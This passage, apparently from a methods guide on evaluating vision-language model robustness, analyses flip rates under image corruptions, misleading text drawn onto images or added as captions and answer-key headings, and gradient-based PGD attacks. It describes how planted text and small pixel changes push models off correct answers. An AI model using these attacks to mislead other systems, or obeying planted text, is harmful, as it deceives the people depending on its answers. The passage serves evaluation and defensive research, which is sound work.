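| Change in accuracy | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |

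Accuracy rose under the overlays, even though they flipped three times as many answers as the shifts did, because of how Wani and colleagues chose the letters. Each image received up to three overlays, none of which named the option the model had already chosen. An overlay could therefore name the correct option only when the model's first answer was wrong, and a model that followed it would gain a correct answer. The rise in accuracy is not evidence that text overlays help.

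Dividing the number of harmful flips by the number of all inputs gives the drop in accuracy before helpful flips offset it. This rate can make weak models look robust, since a model with 40% accuracy can have harmful flips on at most 40% of inputs. Dividing instead by the number of inputs the model first answered correctly avoids that problem and gives the risk that a correct answer will become wrong. However, each model is then evaluated on its own set of questions, and a stronger model's set will usually include harder ones.

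Comparing models on shared questions reduces this difficulty. Dessai started with 60 questions and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way in at least four of five unperturbed trials. This left 52 to 56 questions per model, 45 of them common to all three models. When the image showed only a student's response that matched the model's usual answer, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the other answer in 5.7% of trials on its own 53 questions but in 0.7% on the shared 45.

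### The noise floor

Some answers change even when the input does not. A model that samples its answers may give a different answer each time. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, a provider's servers may not reproduce the calculation exactly.

Suppose a model answers A on 90% of calls and B on 10%, whether or not the image is perturbed. Two calls will disagree 18% of the time, and six calls will include both answers 47% of the time. An evaluator without a control would attribute all these flips to the perturbation.

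As a control, running the original input as many times as the perturbed versions and counting flips in the same way gives the noise floor. Paruchuri and colleagues did this for two Gemini models at temperature 0 by running the original order six times. The table shows their results on two sets of medical questions. They reordered the images in MedFrameQA and the evidence passages in MedXpertQA.

| Questions | Model | Same order six times | Six orderings | Difference |
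|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Most of Gemini 3 Flash's 14% instability on MedFrameQA appeared even without reordering the images, so without the control, one might attribute all of it to image order.

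The difference estimates how much instability the reordering adds, but it doesn't identify which flips the reordering caused. It also tends to shrink as noise increases, because a question already flipped by noise can't count again. When Paruchuri and colleagues reordered answer options for Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 4.9 points at temperature 0 but averaged 2.2 points at higher temperatures. A noise-corrected measure of how much accuracy varied between orderings fell proportionally far less, from 17.3 to 14.1 points, so the smaller difference was poor evidence that order had stopped mattering. Evaluators should report the noise floor and the raw flip rate as well as the difference.

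Log-likelihood scoring on the evaluator's own hardware involves no sampling, so the floor should be close to zero, but a repeat run is an easy way to check. Keeping only questions with stable answers, as Dessai did, also reduces noise, but it removes the questions on which the model is most nearly undecided, which a study of decision boundaries needs.

### How certain a flip rate is

Eight shifted copies of one image are not independent samples. If all 27,944 shifted inputs were independent, the flip rate of 6.2% would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.14 percentage points. If all eight copies of an image always flipped together, the effective sample size would be 3,493, the number of images, and the standard error would be 0.41 points. The true standard error lies between these two values.

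Dependence also weakens the evidence that the 0.3-point fall in accuracy is real. All changes of correctness on a given image go in the same direction, because the clean answer was either right or wrong. If the 1,312 changes were independent, the excess of 76 harmful flips would be about 2.1 standard errors, enough for many researchers to accept the drop as real. But an image vulnerability of 16.8% means the changes came from at most about 590 images. Allowing for this, the excess is at most 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

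Resampling by image accounts for the dependence among results from the same image. The evaluator draws images at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the perturbed versions and repeats of each one, and recalculates the flip rate. After several thousand rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives a 95% confidence interval. If several questions share an image, they should be drawn together.

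Dessai ran 5,000 rounds, each drawing from the 45 shared questions and keeping all three models' answers and all repetitions for each question drawn. The official-key heading had an estimated effect of 19.5 points, with an interval from 13.6 to 25.7. A heading that attributed the answer to a peer reviewer had an estimated effect of 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 5.7, so it may have had no effect. For such comparisons, the evaluator should calculate the difference within each round, because both rates come from the same questions.

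Paruchuri and colleagues resampled by question and got wide intervals, about ±8 points with 150 questions and ±12 to 15 points with 50. They did not include this uncertainty in the differences between reordered and repeated runs. The excess over the noise floor is more convincing as a pattern across all four comparisons than in any one of them.

### Which questions to include

A flip count should exclude questions whose correct answer changes with the perturbation. When reordering images, Paruchuri and colleagues excluded questions that referred to image positions, which removed 52 of 70 questions from the Mantis-Eval benchmark but only 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA.

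Other questions barely depend on the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 88.4% to 40.2% on MMBench, a benchmark of visual perception and reasoning, but only from 31.5% to 24.4% on the university-level MMMU-Pro. A small drop in accuracy under corruption is therefore weaker evidence of robustness on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, because the images contributed only about 7 points to accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

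Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, argue that easy questions hide differences between models because their answers hardly ever change. They designed a test set, Bench-C, to leave such questions out. Starting with 4,000 questions from six benchmarks, they applied 19 types of corruption at five severities and recorded the answers of three small VLMs. For each model and type of corruption, they measured how much the answer varied across the severities:

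$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of severities at which the model chose option $k$. Five identical answers give 0, even if all five are wrong. On a question with four options, three answers of A and two of B give 0.64. Sui and colleagues selected 849 of the 1,750 questions on which every model showed some variation. They scored each question by adding its average variation to a measure of how much its content differed from that of the questions already selected.

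This selection deliberately raises flip rates. The 13 models that Sui and colleagues then tested changed their answers on 20% to 29% of corrupted inputs. The researchers do not present these figures as estimates of natural failure rates.

Easy questions hide differences between models only in the sense that they shrink the gap between flip rates. Suppose that two models never flip on 900 of 1,000 questions, while on the other 100 one flips 20 times and the other 40 times. Their rates are 2% and 4% on the full set, and 20% and 40% on the selected questions. The gap is ten times as wide on the selected questions, but the ratio and the evidence are the same. Selection saves the evaluator from running 900 uninformative questions, but it lets the weaknesses of a few small models determine which questions count. When Sui and colleagues left out one of their three selection models and repeated the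 selection, 641 to 690 of the 849 questions remained, depending on the model they removed.

### What the Robustness Alignment Score adds

A flip count leaves out changes that stop short of a flip. To include them, Sui and colleagues calculate a Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) from the option probabilities before and after corruption. It starts with the gap between confidence and correctness:

$$C = |c - p_{\max}|$$

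where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen answer, and $c$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 0.1 if it is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. The score also uses normalised entropy, $S$, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean to the corrupted image,

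$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive score means that confidence now matches correctness better. The middle term lowers the score further if the match gets worse while the model becomes more certain. The last term lowers it if the match improves while the model becomes less certain.

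Suppose corruption lowers the probability of the correct option A from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises that of B from 0.05 to 0.40. The answer does not flip, but the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the probabilities also become more even, neither penalty applies, and the score is −0.4. The same loss of support for A lowers its log-probability margin over B from 2.9 to 0.2.

In Sui and colleagues' results, most of the score comes from flips. Harmful flips occurred on 12.0% of corrupted inputs and had an average score of −0.709, while helpful flips occurred on 4.8% and averaged +0.462. Inputs where correctness stayed the same averaged about −0.02 and contributed about a fifth of the overall average of −0.08. Eight of the 13 models have the same rank by this score as by accuracy loss, and the others differ by at most two places.

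The score can also be higher for a harmful flip than for an answer that stays correct. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 on the clean image, and corruption spreads the probability over four options. If the correct option still leads with 0.30, the gap is 0.70 and the score is −0.6. If a wrong option leads with 0.30, the gap is 0.30 and the score is −0.2. The margin of the correct option over the strongest wrong one avoids this reversal, since it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

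## Ordinary image changes and misleading text: how often each flips answers

A flip rate describes one kind of change at one strength. Before ranking sideways shifts (6.2%) and text overlays (19.2%) by the flip rates given earlier, an evaluator needs to know how the researchers made each change, whether the correct answer stayed the same, and how many answers a harmless change of similar form would have flipped.

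### Shifts, crops and rotations

Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench under five geometric image changes. The last two columns of the table show the flips that changed correctness, as shares of all perturbed inputs.

| Change | Versions per image | Flip rate | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, either way | 8 | 6.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
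| Border of 4 to 16 pixels added or cropped | 8 | 6.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Shrinking to 90% and resizing back | 1 | 7.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Rescaling, then padding with a plain background | 2 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees, either way | 2 | 12.2% | 5.6% | 3.8% |

In the sideways shift, columns of pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other, so no pixels are lost, although an object at the edge may be split in two. Shrinking and resizing moves nothing and only softens the picture slightly, yet it flips 7.9% of answers. Rotation also requires computing new pixel values, so this resampling may account for some of its 12.2% flip rate. An evaluator could estimate how much by rotating each image 30 degrees and back, which resamples the picture but leaves the scene upright.

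Rosenfeld and colleagues raised a more serious objection, that rotation can change the correct answer. A model that reads the rotated picture correctly would then appear to have made a harmful flip. Wani and colleagues accept that spatial questions are a partial exception and leave a breakdown by question type to later work. In reply, they tested 100 images from GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, using changes that can't move anything in the picture. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of answers, JPEG compression at quality 70 flipped 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and Gaussian noise 2.9%. Shifts in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%.

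This check shows that answers flip even when the layout stays the same, but it used other images and other changes, so it can't show how many of the rotation flips came from outdated answer keys. Rotation caused 1.8 points more harmful flips than helpful ones, compared with 0.3 points for the sideways shift. Rotation may have widened the gap by making the answers worse or by changing which answers were correct. Having a person answer the spatial questions again from the rotated images would settle this.

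### Forty-nine changes at three strengths

Saxena and colleagues tested a much wider range of image changes in VLM-RobustBench. They applied 42 of the 49 changes at low, medium and high severity. The other seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main results come from nine open-weight models on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Each image has a fixed random seed, so every model receives the same altered picture, and the prompt never changes.

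The table gives the average harmful and helpful flips for the 42 graded changes.

| Severity | MMBench, harmful | MMBench, helpful | MMMU-Pro, harmful | MMMU-Pro, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Medium | 3.4% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

On MMBench, harmful flips more than triple from low to high severity while helpful flips rise only a little, so the drop in accuracy reflects most of the harmful flips. On MMMU-Pro, where the images contribute less to accuracy, the numbers of harmful and helpful flips are closer. Low-severity changes there alter the correctness of 3.9% of answers but lower accuracy by only 0.4 points.

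These averages combine many harmless settings with a few destructive ones. At low severity, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and change lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most one point. At high severity, 38 combinations lowered it by more than ten points.

The paper gives conflicting rates of harmful flips on MMBench for the seven on/off changes. The rate is 12.3% in the summary by severity, but the rates for the individual changes average 6.8%. The lower figure must be right, because these changes reduced accuracy by 5.3 points on average, and 12.3% harmful flips with 1.6% helpful ones would have reduced it by more than ten.

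Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, mirroring it by 6.9 and removing colour by 3.2. Inverting the colours can change the correct answer to a question about colour, though Saxena and colleagues present it, like turning the image upside down, as a trivial change with catastrophic effects. Mirroring can also change the correct answer, because it swaps left and right. The graded changes may have a similar problem. The MMBench category with the largest average loss (5.3 points) is image style, and a filter that makes a photograph look like a poster may change its style. Part of the reported fragility could therefore come from answer keys that are wrong for the changed images, and the flip rates alone don't show how large that part is.

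### Why visible severity is a poor guide to harm

The mildest glass blur in VLM-RobustBench lowers MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points across the nine models. Reducing brightness to a tenth of its original level lowers them by 1.6 points, even though a person would find the darkened image hard to make out and the blurred one almost normal.

The way each change alters the pixels may explain this. Darkening multiplies every value by 0.1, so neighbouring values of 200 and 100 become 20 and 10. The outlines stay in place, and the brighter side of each edge remains brighter. Glass blur scrambles pixels over short distances, which breaks up thin lines and small letters. Saxena and colleagues propose that this scrambling makes the patches inconsistent with what the vision encoder learned in training, whereas darkening, noise and compression preserve local structure.

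Their results partly support this. Nine spatial and resampling changes make up about a fifth of the settings but account for 65.5% of the losses above ten points on MMBench. JPEG compression at quality 20, which leaves visible blocks, lowers the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by well under one point. But solarisation lowers scores by 5.6 points at its mildest setting, even though it doesn't move anything in the image. It inverts only the brightest tones, so a white shirt may become darker than the grey wall behind it. The models may depend on which areas are lighter than others as well as on the position of edges. Nobody has tested either explanation directly here.

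The figures for strong darkening are not entirely consistent. The paper lists an average accuracy loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models, but harmful flips in those models average only 3.1%, and accuracy can't fall by more than the share of harmful flips. The comparison with glass blur doesn't depend on the 4.0-point figure. Across the nine models, mild glass blur causes harmful flips on 10.7% of questions and strong darkening on 4.2%.

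Glass blur also does less damage as its severity setting rises. For the InternVL models, the loss falls from 9.8 points at low severity to 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. The listed settings increase only the smoothing, so the stronger versions may smooth away some of the scrambling. Testing smoothing and scrambling separately would show whether that is the reason.

It is less clear how common such reversals are. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a stronger version of a change reduced accuracy less than a weaker one, and found violations in 30.2% of sequences on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reflect true model behaviour because the image changes are deterministic. That removes one source of noise, but the choice of questions is still a matter of chance. A single question out of 532 on MMMU-Pro changes accuracy by 0.19 points, which is enough to produce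 a violation. The three-point fall for glass blur is much better evidence than the overall count.

Upsampling by a factor of six causes the largest losses, between 26 and 34 points. Anyone reusing this test should check the resulting images first, because enlarging a picture sixfold and cropping it to the original frame would remove most of the scene. Answers would then flip because the evidence was missing.

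Evaluators should choose the strength of each image change based on the cameras and software that a system will use, not on how bad the pictures look, and report results for each strength separately. An average would hide the reversal for glass blur.

### Text drawn onto the image

Drawing "Answer is B" on a picture covers part of the scene, adds sharp edges, and gives the model words to read. Wani and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the text with a box of random characters and an empty box, both the same size and in the same place as the text. The table shows the flip rates on SEED-Bench.

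| Overlay | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer is" and an option letter | 19.2% | 20.3% |
| Random characters | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Empty box | 4.3% | 8.4% |

The rate for the empty box measures the effect of covering part of the picture. The difference between random characters and the empty box, 2.1 points for Qwen, estimates what letter shapes add. The remaining 12.8 points come from the content of the message. Gemma's total is slightly higher, but the content adds only 7.9 points. Without the controls, an evaluator would conclude that the two models are about equally susceptible to misleading text.

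Wani and colleagues conclude that the model treats the overlay as an instruction. The controls don't quite establish this, because "Answer is B" differs from random characters in several ways. It uses real words, names an option, and asserts that the option is correct. An overlay with only the letter B would test the effect of naming an option. Counting how many flips went to the named option would also help, since a model following the message should choose B.

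The flip rate also depends on which letters the researchers drew. No overlay named the option that the model had already chosen. If each image had received a fourth overlay naming that option, and this overlay had never changed the answer, the flip rate would have been about 14% instead of 19.2%.

The same design makes it hard to compare how often the overlays made correct answers wrong (10.7%) with how often they corrected wrong ones (22%). When the first answer was correct, all three overlays named wrong options, so a model that always chose the option named in the overlay would have gone wrong 100% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, only one of the three overlays named the correct option, so the same model would have corrected its answer 33% of the time. Wani and colleagues argue that the model resists most overlays because 22% is below 33%.

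It does on correct answers. But the model followed at most about two thirds of the overlays that named the correct option, a figure that assumes those overlays caused every repair. The model therefore seems much more likely to follow an overlay when the picture also supports the named option. Flip rates from overlays that name random options would average over these very different cases.

### Who the text appears to come from

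Dessai's GradeTrap experiment varied only the apparent source of the conflicting answer on the card beside the student's response. The answer, its position and its style were the same under every heading.

Attributing the answer to a teacher added 6.9 points (95% interval 3.2 to 11.1), compared with the 19.5 points for the official key and the uncertain peer-reviewer effect reported earlier. When the conflicting answer appeared in the student's own response and there was no card, the models chose it in 5.2% of trials, about as often as under the neutral heading, so the presence of a second answer did not explain these effects.

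The vision-language models answered in their own words, so a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified 86% of the replies. A human auditor checked a sample of 75 and agreed with it in 98.5% of the cases they were reasonably confident about, so misclassification is unlikely to explain a 19.5-point difference.

Both answers were defensible, so a person with no strong view might reasonably defer to an answer key, although the prompt told the models to ignore it. Dessai also found that models sometimes gave wrong answers to objective questions after seeing a false key, but did not count how often this happened, so the size of the effect on questions with one correct answer is unknown.

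### Whether typed overlays stand in for handwriting

Most researchers add misleading text digitally, but a system in use would see physical signs, labels and notes. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compared digital and handwritten text in the same scenes. Nine contributors photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 objects and 206 words. For the clean version, the researchers painted over the word in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. For the synthetic version, they typed the word back onto the note in the original ink colour.

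Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with the handwritten word and 36 points with the typed word. Tests with typed text therefore overstate the danger of handwritten text for these models, perhaps because a standard font is easier to recognise than handwriting.

For twelve models that write answers, the two attacks had similar success on average. The handwritten word misled a model on 325 of the photographs and the typed word on 297. Both succeeded on only 201, so the typed word failed on 38% of the photographs where handwriting had misled the model. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but too little to predict which photographs will cause errors. These counts support a weaker conclusion than that of Westerhoff and colleagues, who take the similar averages as evidence that synthetic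 attacks closely reproduce real ones. Even the averages can differ for a single model. Gemma 3 12B answered 52.0% correctly with handwriting and 64.8% with typed text.

Typed overlays give a reasonable estimate of the average flip rate for models that write answers, but photographs are worth taking to test a particular model or sign. The study's success rates are out of date, since its newest models are from 2025.

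Accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture. However, the contributors did not photograph the same scene with notes of different sizes, so a larger note may also have meant a smaller or less prominent object. An evaluator can avoid this problem with digital text by enlarging it while keeping everything else the same.

### Irrelevant captions in the prompt

Misleading text can also enter through the prompt. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when given a caption that doesn't contain it. They first checked that the captions were irrelevant, because following a useful hint would not be a mistake. A language model answered every candidate question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. The researchers kept a question about the image only if the model answered correctly with the image and with both,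 but incorrectly with the caption alone.

They then tested seven open-weight models on about 2,000 of these questions. Depending on the model, adding the caption caused harmful flips on 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions that the model had answered correctly from the image alone. The average was 11.3% for charts, 10.5% for radiology images and 6.8% for photographs.

A caption also makes the prompt longer, so the researchers replaced it with three kinds of control text of the same length.

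| Added text | What it shares with the true caption | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own caption | Everything | 7.8% |
| Caption of another image from the same domain | Length and fluent style | 5.8% |
| The image's own caption with the words shuffled | Length and vocabulary | 5.6% |
| Repeated filler sentence | Length only | 3.6% |

The true caption flipped the most answers in all seven models. Filler alone produced nearly half of the harmful flips, so Zhou and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their rates measure the content of the caption and not the length of the prompt. The content accounts for the 4.2-point difference between the true caption and the filler. About half of that difference disappears when the caption describes a different image, and about half disappears when its words are in random order. Both relevance to the scene and readable sentences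 therefore seem to contribute.

The captions also changed some wrong answers to correct ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest rate of harmful flips, 13.6%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.0 point because 128 answers changed from right to wrong and 107 from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a harmful flip rate of 5.4% but lost 2.8 points, with 96 answers changing from right to wrong and 39 from wrong to right. The captions did not contain the answers, so the corrections are not evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B used the captions well. With four options, a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes pick the correct one by chance.

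How tempting a caption is may matter more than whether there is one. For another set of 63 questions about images, a person wrote captions that mention the wrong options without answering the question. For a question about what is visible at the top of a painting, the caption mentions the sun, an eagle and pigeons, which are the three wrong answers. The open models made harmful flips on 27.4% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 9.1% (5 of 55) for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% (7 of 60) for Claude Sonnet 5. A change of two questions would erase the difference between Gemini and Claude. The questions and images also differ from those in the main set, so the rise from 7.8% to 27.4% is not purely an effect of the wording.

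Captions found by search also need to be checked for relevance to the question. Zhou and colleagues paired questions from existing benchmarks with captions on similar topics, then used a language model to find any that were relevant. It rejected 9.6% of the pairs, 5.8% because the caption supported a wrong option and 3.7% because it gave the correct one. Without this filter, the experiment would have mixed irrelevant text with false evidence and hints.

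Warning the model does not seem to help much. Zhou and colleagues added a warning that the caption might be irrelevant, and harmful flips rose by about a tenth on the main test set. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, and susceptibility remained largely unchanged. Every prompt in GradeTrap included an instruction to ignore the official key, so there is no comparison to show whether the instruction reduced the effect.

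### What a matched control must hold fixed

To test whether "Answer is B" flips more answers in the image or in the prompt, an evaluator should use the same questions, clean answers and wrong option in both tests. Both should also use the same number of versions per image, since image vulnerability rises with every extra version.

Each test needs its own control because the two placements have different side effects. Text in the image covers part of the scene, so its control should be meaningless text with the same position, area, font and colour. Text in the prompt makes the input longer, so its control should be filler of the same length in the same place. The evaluator can then subtract each control's flip rate from that of its test and compare how much the message adds in each placement. If the evaluator subtracted the flip rate for an empty box from the image result and nothing from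 the prompt result, text in the prompt would look more harmful than it is.

Blur and rotation are harder to match in strength, because no amount of blur is equivalent to a given angle of rotation. An evaluator can compare them at strengths that occur in the intended use, such as the blur and tilt measured in a sample of scanned forms, but the result then applies only to those forms. Both changes must also leave the correct answers the same, so the evaluator may need to remove questions about direction from both tests.

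The differences from control reported above can't be ranked against each other, because they come from different models and questions and measure different things. The content of a text overlay added 12.8 points for Qwen3-VL-2B when every change of answer is counted. The official-key heading added 19.5 points, counted as answers that match the card. A true caption added 4.2 points, counted as harmful flips among answers that were correct at first. To find out which kind of misleading text is most dangerous for a given model, an evaluator would have to run all three on the same questions and count flips the same way.

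## Optimised attacks and the distance to the boundary

The flip rates in the previous section come from changes that researchers chose in advance, such as a 30-degree rotation or the words "Answer is B". An optimised attack uses the model's gradients to search for a small pixel change that flips the answer. The size of each successful change is an upper bound on the input distance.

### Lowering the margin step by step

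The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). To look for harmful flips, the evaluator takes an image that the model answers correctly and lowers the margin of the correct option over the adversarial option. The gradient of this margin has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. PGD moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats:

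$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x m(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection back into the budget $\epsilon$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, write the same update with a plus sign because their attacker increases a loss.

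Suppose a red value starts at 120, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. Four steps in the same direction take the value to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The value can still decrease if the sign of its gradient changes later. The update ignores the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits every pixel value separately, so there is no reason to move a less influential pixel by a smaller amount.

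The strongest wrong option can change during the search, so the evaluator should identify it again at every step. To count all flips rather than only harmful ones, the attack should lower the margin of the model's clean answer over its strongest competitor, whether or not the clean answer is correct.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD at a single budget shows only whether the search found a flip within that budget. To estimate the input distance, the evaluator can repeat the attack at different budgets. If it fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next budget to try is 6/255. If it succeeds there and fails at 5/255, the estimated distance is 6/255. The success at 6/255 is certain, but the failure at 5/255 may only mean that the search missed a closer flip. (Ruling one out requires a bound on how fast the scores can change, which the next section covers.)

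Other attacks look for the smallest change directly. Ngnawé and colleagues used one called FAB, with no limit on the size of the change, to estimate the input distances of their test images. They checked the estimates against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For each classifier, they compared its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 image set and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This close agreement suggests that the estimates were good at that distance, though it doesn't test them for each image.

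### Estimating the distance from one gradient

A single gradient is enough for a rough estimate. For a small change $\delta$, the margin is approximately

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for pixel value $i$. As in the linear example earlier, the strongest change moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$, against the sign of its gradient. The margin then falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The answer flips when this reduction equals the margin, so

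$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

For a budget that limits the Euclidean length of the change, the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient instead.

In this example, two images have pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The first has a margin of 1.5, and the absolute values of its gradient entries sum to 100, so its estimated distance to the boundary is 0.015, or 3.8/255. The second has a margin of 3.0 and a gradient sum of 400, so its estimated distance is 0.0075, or 1.9/255. The image with the larger margin is nearer the boundary, as with the street and kitchen scenes earlier.

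The same reversal can occur between the options of a single question. If A leads B by 1.5 with a gradient sum of 100, and leads C by 3.0 with a gradient sum of 400, the boundary with C is nearer, even though B has the second-highest score. The evaluator should therefore compute the estimate for every competing option and keep the smallest.

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, applies this estimate repeatedly. It finds the option with the nearest estimated boundary, moves the image just far enough to reach it, and computes new gradients there, repeating these steps until the answer flips. Because the gradient changes along the way, the one-gradient estimate can be too large or too small, whereas the size of the change that DeepFool finally finds is a true upper bound on the distance to the boundary. An evaluator can check the estimate by moving the first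 image by 1/255 along the attack direction, which should reduce the margin by about 0.39. If the margin falls by only 0.2, the slope is already flattening and the estimate of 3.8/255 is probably too low.

Preprocessing can cause a larger error. CLIP's standard preprocessing divides pixel values by roughly 0.27, so a gradient taken after this step gives a distance in the rescaled units. Reading it as a distance in pixel values overstates it almost fourfold.

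The estimate is attractive because it is fast. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, applied a version of it to 14 image classifiers, with ten images each, in 27 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card. AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to process 1,000 images for one of those classifiers.

They also tested whether the estimate ranks models in the same order as a PGD attack does. The two rankings agreed on 79% of model pairs for image classifiers and CLIP-type models. For five versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM built on CLIP's vision encoder, the rankings agreed on only 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

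The LLaVA result is weak evidence against the estimate. The models wrote free answers, so there was no fixed competing option from which to compute a margin. The researchers instead used a score based only on the likelihood of one answer. They divided it by the Euclidean length of the gradient, although the attack had an L-infinity budget. Four of the five versions also had similar accuracy under attack (85% to 91%), which made six of the ten pairs hard to order. A fairer test would use multiple-choice questions and divide real margins by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is the norm that matches an L-infinity budget.

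### When the margin ranks images by distance

If every image had the same gradient sum, ranking images by margin would be the same as ranking them by distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the two rankings agree for every pair of inputs. They measure how close a model comes to this with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

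A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they put as many pairs in the same order as in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order.

They also proved that margin consistency is exactly the condition under which a threshold on the margin can separate vulnerable images from the rest at every budget. Without it, a threshold can fail, as in the example above. At a budget of 3/255, only the second image is vulnerable, but it has the larger margin, so any threshold low enough to leave out the first image also leaves out the second.

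In the 2024 tests, tau was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 robust classifiers, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the two exceptions mentioned earlier. To catch 95% of the images that an attack at 8/255 could flip, an operator of one of the 30 consistent models would also flag 12% to 33% of the images that the attack could not flip. For the other two models, this false alarm rate would be about 83%.

Robustness did not predict consistency. The model with a tau of 0.43 had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 models. For the two inconsistent models, Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 images to train a small network to predict an input's distance to the boundary from the classifier's internal features. This raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the features contained information about distance that was missing from the margin.

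Nobody appears to have repeated this test on individual inputs to a VLM. An ordinary VLM would be a poor subject at 8/255, because almost every answer flips, leaving hardly any robust images to separate from the vulnerable ones. A VLM with a robust encoder, or a much smaller budget, would suit the test better. Even a good correlation on clean images would not make the margin a reliable way to detect attacks, because Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that a VLM's confidence can be altered without changing its answer.

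### How many answers an attack can flip

Wani and colleagues ran PGD on Qwen3-VL-2B with 400 SEED-Bench items and a budget of 8/255. They also ran two versions of the attack, one that limited the change to low spatial frequencies (gradual variations across the picture, such as soft shading) and one that limited it to high spatial frequencies (fine texture and sharp edges). After each step, they removed any part of the change outside the chosen band and then applied the budget.

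| Frequencies the attack could use | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The same model's flip rate never exceeded 19.2% under the ordinary changes and text overlays described earlier. Most of the answers that did not flip under those changes must therefore have had a boundary within 8/255 in some direction.

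Wani and colleagues do not explain how the two rates differ. All six reported figures correspond to whole numbers of items out of 400, so both rates seem to be calculated over every item. The success rate is unlikely to be the share of harmful flips, because that share can't exceed the model's clean accuracy, which was 61.7% on the main SEED-Bench samples. It could be the share of items answered wrongly after the attack. If about 95% of answers flipped, and a third of the flips from a wrong answer landed on the correct one, about 85% of the final answers would be wrong. That is close to the reported figures, but other definitions could also fit. Until the definition is clear, the flip rate is safer to cite.

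The near-equal rates show that either band is enough for an attack, so smoothing away fine noise would not be a sufficient defence. The model could still be more sensitive to one band than the other, since a difference would be hard to detect when about 95% of answers flip in every condition. Finding the smallest successful change within each band would be a better comparison, and it would complement the random-noise tests in the same bands described in a later section.

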